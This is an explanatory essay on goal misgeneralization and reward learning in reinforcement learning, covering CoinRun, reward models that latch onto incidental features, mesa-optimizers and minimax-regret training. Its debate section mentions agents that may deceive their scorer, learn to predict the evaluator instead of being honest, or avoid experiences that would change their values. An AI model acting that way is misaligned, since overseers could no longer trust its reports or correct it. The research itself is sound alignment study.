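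In one example, an agent gains reward by eating apples and loses it when monsters catch it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training contained the evidence it needed, because apples earned reward and shields never did, but an agent that slightly overvalued shields lost little reward in 25 steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and behaved correctly.

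Another agent learned to imitate through training on a correct reward. It had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and during training an expert guide often visited them in the right order. The researchers then replaced the guide with one that used a bad order. The agent followed this guide and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe its penalties. It had only ever been rewarded for the right order, but following the guide had always been a good way to find that order.

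Copying examples, with no reinforcement learning, can produce the same kind of failure as optimizing a reward. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten conversations in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher continued the pattern of putting a question first and output "What's 6?" before the answer.

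Language models trained with a reward can also learn incidental patterns. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the training data were factually and logically correct, but an answer's position was a clue to whether it was right. The models learned to rely on position, and the answers they selected diverged from their written reasoning. Further training without the clue reversed the change, though unevenly.

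### Why the true reward doesn't exclude these policies

Training selects a policy that earns a high return in the training situations. Many policies can do this yet behave quite differently in other situations, as in the corridor with the coin. Optimizing a reward therefore makes a policy optimal, at best, in the situations it was trained on.

Agents trained on the right reward can still pursue the wrong goal, which weakens the case for restricting the search to the optimizer class $\Pi(\mathcal{R})$. The expected return $J_r(\pi)$ averages over the situations a policy starts in and the states it then reaches. In the usual CoinRun levels, a policy that runs to the right-hand end gets the coin as reliably as one that runs to the coin, so it is also optimal for the true reward. It therefore belongs to $\Pi(\mathcal{R})$ even if $\mathcal{R}$ contains only the true reward, and a smaller reward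 class cannot exclude it.

We could define $\Pi(\mathcal{R})$ more strictly, by requiring a policy to be optimal in every possible level, which would exclude "run right". But training measures returns only on the levels it uses, and we can't identify the policies that meet the stricter requirement from those returns. Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where several rewards explain the same behaviour. In CoinRun the designers know the reward, but several goals still explain the agent's success.

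"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests which wrong goals agents are likely to learn. An agent may learn a proxy for the real goal because the proxy depends on features that are easier for the network to learn, or because it is achieved more often than the real goal. In one of the paper's games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest they opened used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one in testing, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for.

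### Does a trained policy pursue reward at all?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described this gap before Langosco's experiments. The paper calls the criterion that training uses to select a network the *base objective*. The selected network may just follow learned rules, or it may search among possible plans for one that scores well on an internal objective. The paper calls a network that searches this way a *mesa-optimizer* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. Once training ends, the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective, so in a new situation a mesa-optimizer pursues its mesa-objective even if the two objectives favor different actions.

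Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which. None of the experiments above shows that an agent searches internally, but an agent can pursue the wrong goal competently with or without such a search.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) goes further and questions whether we should think of reward as a goal at all. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to pick up rubbish in similar situations. The robot has never acted *in order to* have the button pressed, so training has not strengthened that motive. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't ensure that they pursue reward either, because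 it selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. Turner later limited the essay's scope to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment.

Paul Christiano replied to the essay that a policy that understands the world well will do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time unless reward and task completion coincide perfectly. Steve Byrnes answered that an agent might come to value the task early on, while the two still coincide, and then avoid experiences that would change its values. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible when reward always differs slightly from task completion, as it does with human feedback. Richard Ngo thought Turner had a good point but had stated it far too strongly, and Chris van Merwijk,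 one of Hubinger's co-authors, thought their paper had already made it.

Turner has since accepted that language models have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, which makes it easier for training to strengthen reward-seeking. The experiments with game-playing agents can't settle this dispute, because those agents have no such concept.

If Turner is right, the policy pursues things that happened to accompany high scores, whereas if Christiano is right, it may pursue the scores themselves, by deceiving the scorer if necessary. Two-stage training is meant to produce neither outcome. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's verdicts may learn to predict the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every verdict during training is correct, because the two behaviors differ only when the evaluator makes a mistake.

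### Planning at run time, or retraining

Some systems keep a reward function and use it to choose each action. They predict the results of several plans, score them and carry out the best one. With the true CoinRun reward and an accurate model of the game, such a planner would find the coin anywhere, because running past it would score nothing. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a disagreement between Turner and the writer gwern, who holds that many reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. Planners of this kind are one reason they disagree.

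Retraining after a change can also correct a policy, as it did with moved walls and disabled legs, but the agent has to make mistakes first. *Two notions of a goal* points out that once its training ends, an agent can only choose actions, while a continual learner also keeps adjusting what it aims for. Shah and colleagues tested a continual learner with the true reward in a tree-chopping game where trees grow back more slowly when few are left. As the agent became skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut fewer trees. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

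Neither remedy helps if the reward itself is wrong:

| System in a new situation | With the true reward | With a wrong reward that fitted the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | May pursue a proxy | May pursue the wrong reward or another proxy |
| Run-time planner with an accurate model | Pursues the intended goal | Pursues the wrong goal competently |
| Policy retrained after the change | Can learn the intended goal, at the cost of mistakes | Learns to pursue the wrong goal in the new situation |

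Shah and colleagues illustrate the planner's failure with an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Alice scores each flight as minus its price, minus 5 for each stop and minus 3 for flying at night. In the training examples, she picks expensive non-stop flights over cheaper ones with a stop. The assistant finds a reward that explains every choice, but this reward adds the price and gives 2 points for a night flight. If the options are two non-stop flights, one by day with a price of 4 and one by night with a price of 8, Alice would score them −4 and −11. The assistant scores them 4 and 10, so it optimizes its learned reward perfectly by booking the flight that is worse for Alice.

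*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that if a planner's reward model is biased, improving its model of the environment helps it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues discuss a safeguard in which the system keeps all the functions that fit the data and asks a person when those functions disagree. The assistant would then ask Alice about the night flight, but a system that required all the functions to agree might ask about almost everything.

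Real planners also rarely search to the end of a task, and often rely instead on a learned estimate of how good a position is, much like the critic in CoinRun. A planner that used that critic and searched only a few steps ahead would probably have headed for the wall, even with the true reward for those steps. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents generate their own targets and plan towards them, and a separate estimator can reject bad targets. This reduces goal misgeneralization, but only as far as the estimator is reliable in the new situation.

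### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

Reward models can learn to rely on incidental features, just as policies can. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 comparisons, labeled using a known true reward. The models' inputs included everything relevant to that reward. The researchers then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true one.

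| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, so it gave even higher scores when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head. In the reaching task, the policy folded the robot's arm and spun it very fast.

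In the reaching task, the problem was the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward gave the spinning policy an average score of 45.0 and the good policy only 3.4, so the algorithm had found a policy that the reward favoured. Tien and colleagues contrast this with goal misgeneralization, where a policy can fail even though its reward is perfect. Two-stage training can have both problems, since the learned reward may misgeneralize people's judgements and the policy may then misgeneralize that reward.

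The true reward for reaching depended on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. The policy improved considerably as the researchers removed more of these irrelevant features. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted these improvements, and in some cases higher accuracy accompanied a worse policy.

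Direct imitation has the same weakness. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites earlier studies of this *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on features that merely accompany the right answer, in behavioural cloning, reinforcement learning and reward learning. Tien and colleagues cite evidence that giving a policy trained by imitation more information can make it perform worse.

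### Seeking out the levels where goals differ

Moving a few coins works if somebody knows in advance what to move. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a training method that finds the informative levels automatically. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in that level does badly on the true goal.

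Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The paper's first theorem shows that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may return a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. That policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 1%, for example, training may stop at this policy. But if every level in deployment is distinguishing and pursuing the proxy loses more than 0.5 on each, the policy's average loss in deployment exceeds 0.5.

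The proposed remedy is to minimize the worst *regret*. On a level $\ell$, the regret of a policy is

$$G(\pi; \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \ell) - V(\pi; \ell),$$

where $V$ is the expected return under the true reward. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the policy trains on them. If the policy ignores the coin, the adversary can keep choosing levels where this is costly.

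The paper's second theorem guarantees that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any mixture of the available levels. The proof is simple when the policy can observe the whole level, because some policy is then optimal on every level and has zero regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any mixture. Minimizing regret also works better than maximizing the worst return, which would let an adversary choose levels where every policy scores badly.

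Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games, varying the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture needed about 10% to learn the intended goal in two of the games, one where the cheese was usually in a corner and one with keys and chests. It needed only 1% in the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

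When distinguishing levels made up 1% of the mixture, every regret-based method learned the intended goal in the corner game. The strongest method could also edit levels and used the exact best possible return for each one. It succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. If its edits could create distinguishing levels, it could succeed even when the original mixture contained none.

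Outside simple mazes, developers don't usually know the best possible return, so a more realistic version estimated it from the highest return achieved so far. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieved a high return there by chance, and the adversary's estimate of how much return the agent was missing was too low.

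The guarantee also requires the reward to be reliable in the rare levels. Suppose a learned reward is given for reaching the right-hand end of a CoinRun level instead of the coin. An agent that always runs right then has no regret under that reward, wherever the coin is, so maximizing regret doesn't lead the adversary to choose levels with moved coins. Minimax regret can correct a policy that pursues a different goal from the one its reward specifies, but it can't detect errors in the reward itself.

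### How earlier goals persist

Developers often train a model in several stages, and goals from one stage can affect what it learns in the next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes. The objects came in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents learned to reach one object, and 96 then learned to reach a second. The researchers tested every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, which included a new colour and new shapes.

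The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent, given that they had never had to choose between most of the objects during training. Brown and Young used the results from some pairs of objects to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating. For 89.7% of the other pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, whereas colour had mattered more in Langosco's yellow-line maze. The agents also kept values from the first training stage after the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of the stages could change the result.

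Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model called *latent policy gradients*. It gives each feature a value and adjusts the values in each training stage until the total for the training object reaches a target. In a simplified version, all features start at 0 and learn equally fast, and the target is 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 2 points each. A red diamond then already scores 2 for being red, so training on it adds only 1 point each to red and diamond. The final values are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for diamond. If the agent is then offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, it should choose the cross about 73% of the time when it reaches either, even though it learned about diamonds last. If the second training object had been a black diamond, diamond would have ended with 2 points, the same as cross.

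The full model allows features to be learned at different speeds and to affect one another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 shared parameters to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. A version fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents. But a version that ignored stage order did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect. All the agents used the same kind of network and the same algorithm, and each had only one training run. Both stages also used reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how goals learned through SFT would survive later training on a reward.

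### The missing comparison with imitation

None of these experiments compares an agent trained on a reward with one that copies demonstrations from the same levels. Langosco, Abdel Sadek, Brown and their respective colleagues all used PPO. Shah and colleagues used another reinforcement learning algorithm for their grid games, and they didn't compare Gopher with a reward-trained model. The experiments show that optimizing the correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue the intended goal, but we can't tell from them whether copying would fail more often, less often or differently.

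Either result is plausible. A policy trained by imitation could easily learn the same proxy, as in the corridor. It might also get stuck more often, which would hide its goal. A reward-trained agent gets more practice and can discover facts that successful demonstrations omit, such as that collecting shields earns no reward. But practice also makes it better at pursuing whatever proxy it has learned.

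For a fair comparison, researchers could record an expert on levels where the coin is always at the end, then use the same recordings to train one policy by imitation and to learn a reward. They could optimize a second policy against that reward, freeze both policies, and test them with the coin moved. Also testing a planner that uses the learned reward at run time, and a policy trained on the true reward, would help separate errors in the reward from errors in the policy. The researchers would need to record where each agent went as well as whether it got the coin, and to repeat the experiment with the coin moved in 1% or 2% of the demonstrations.
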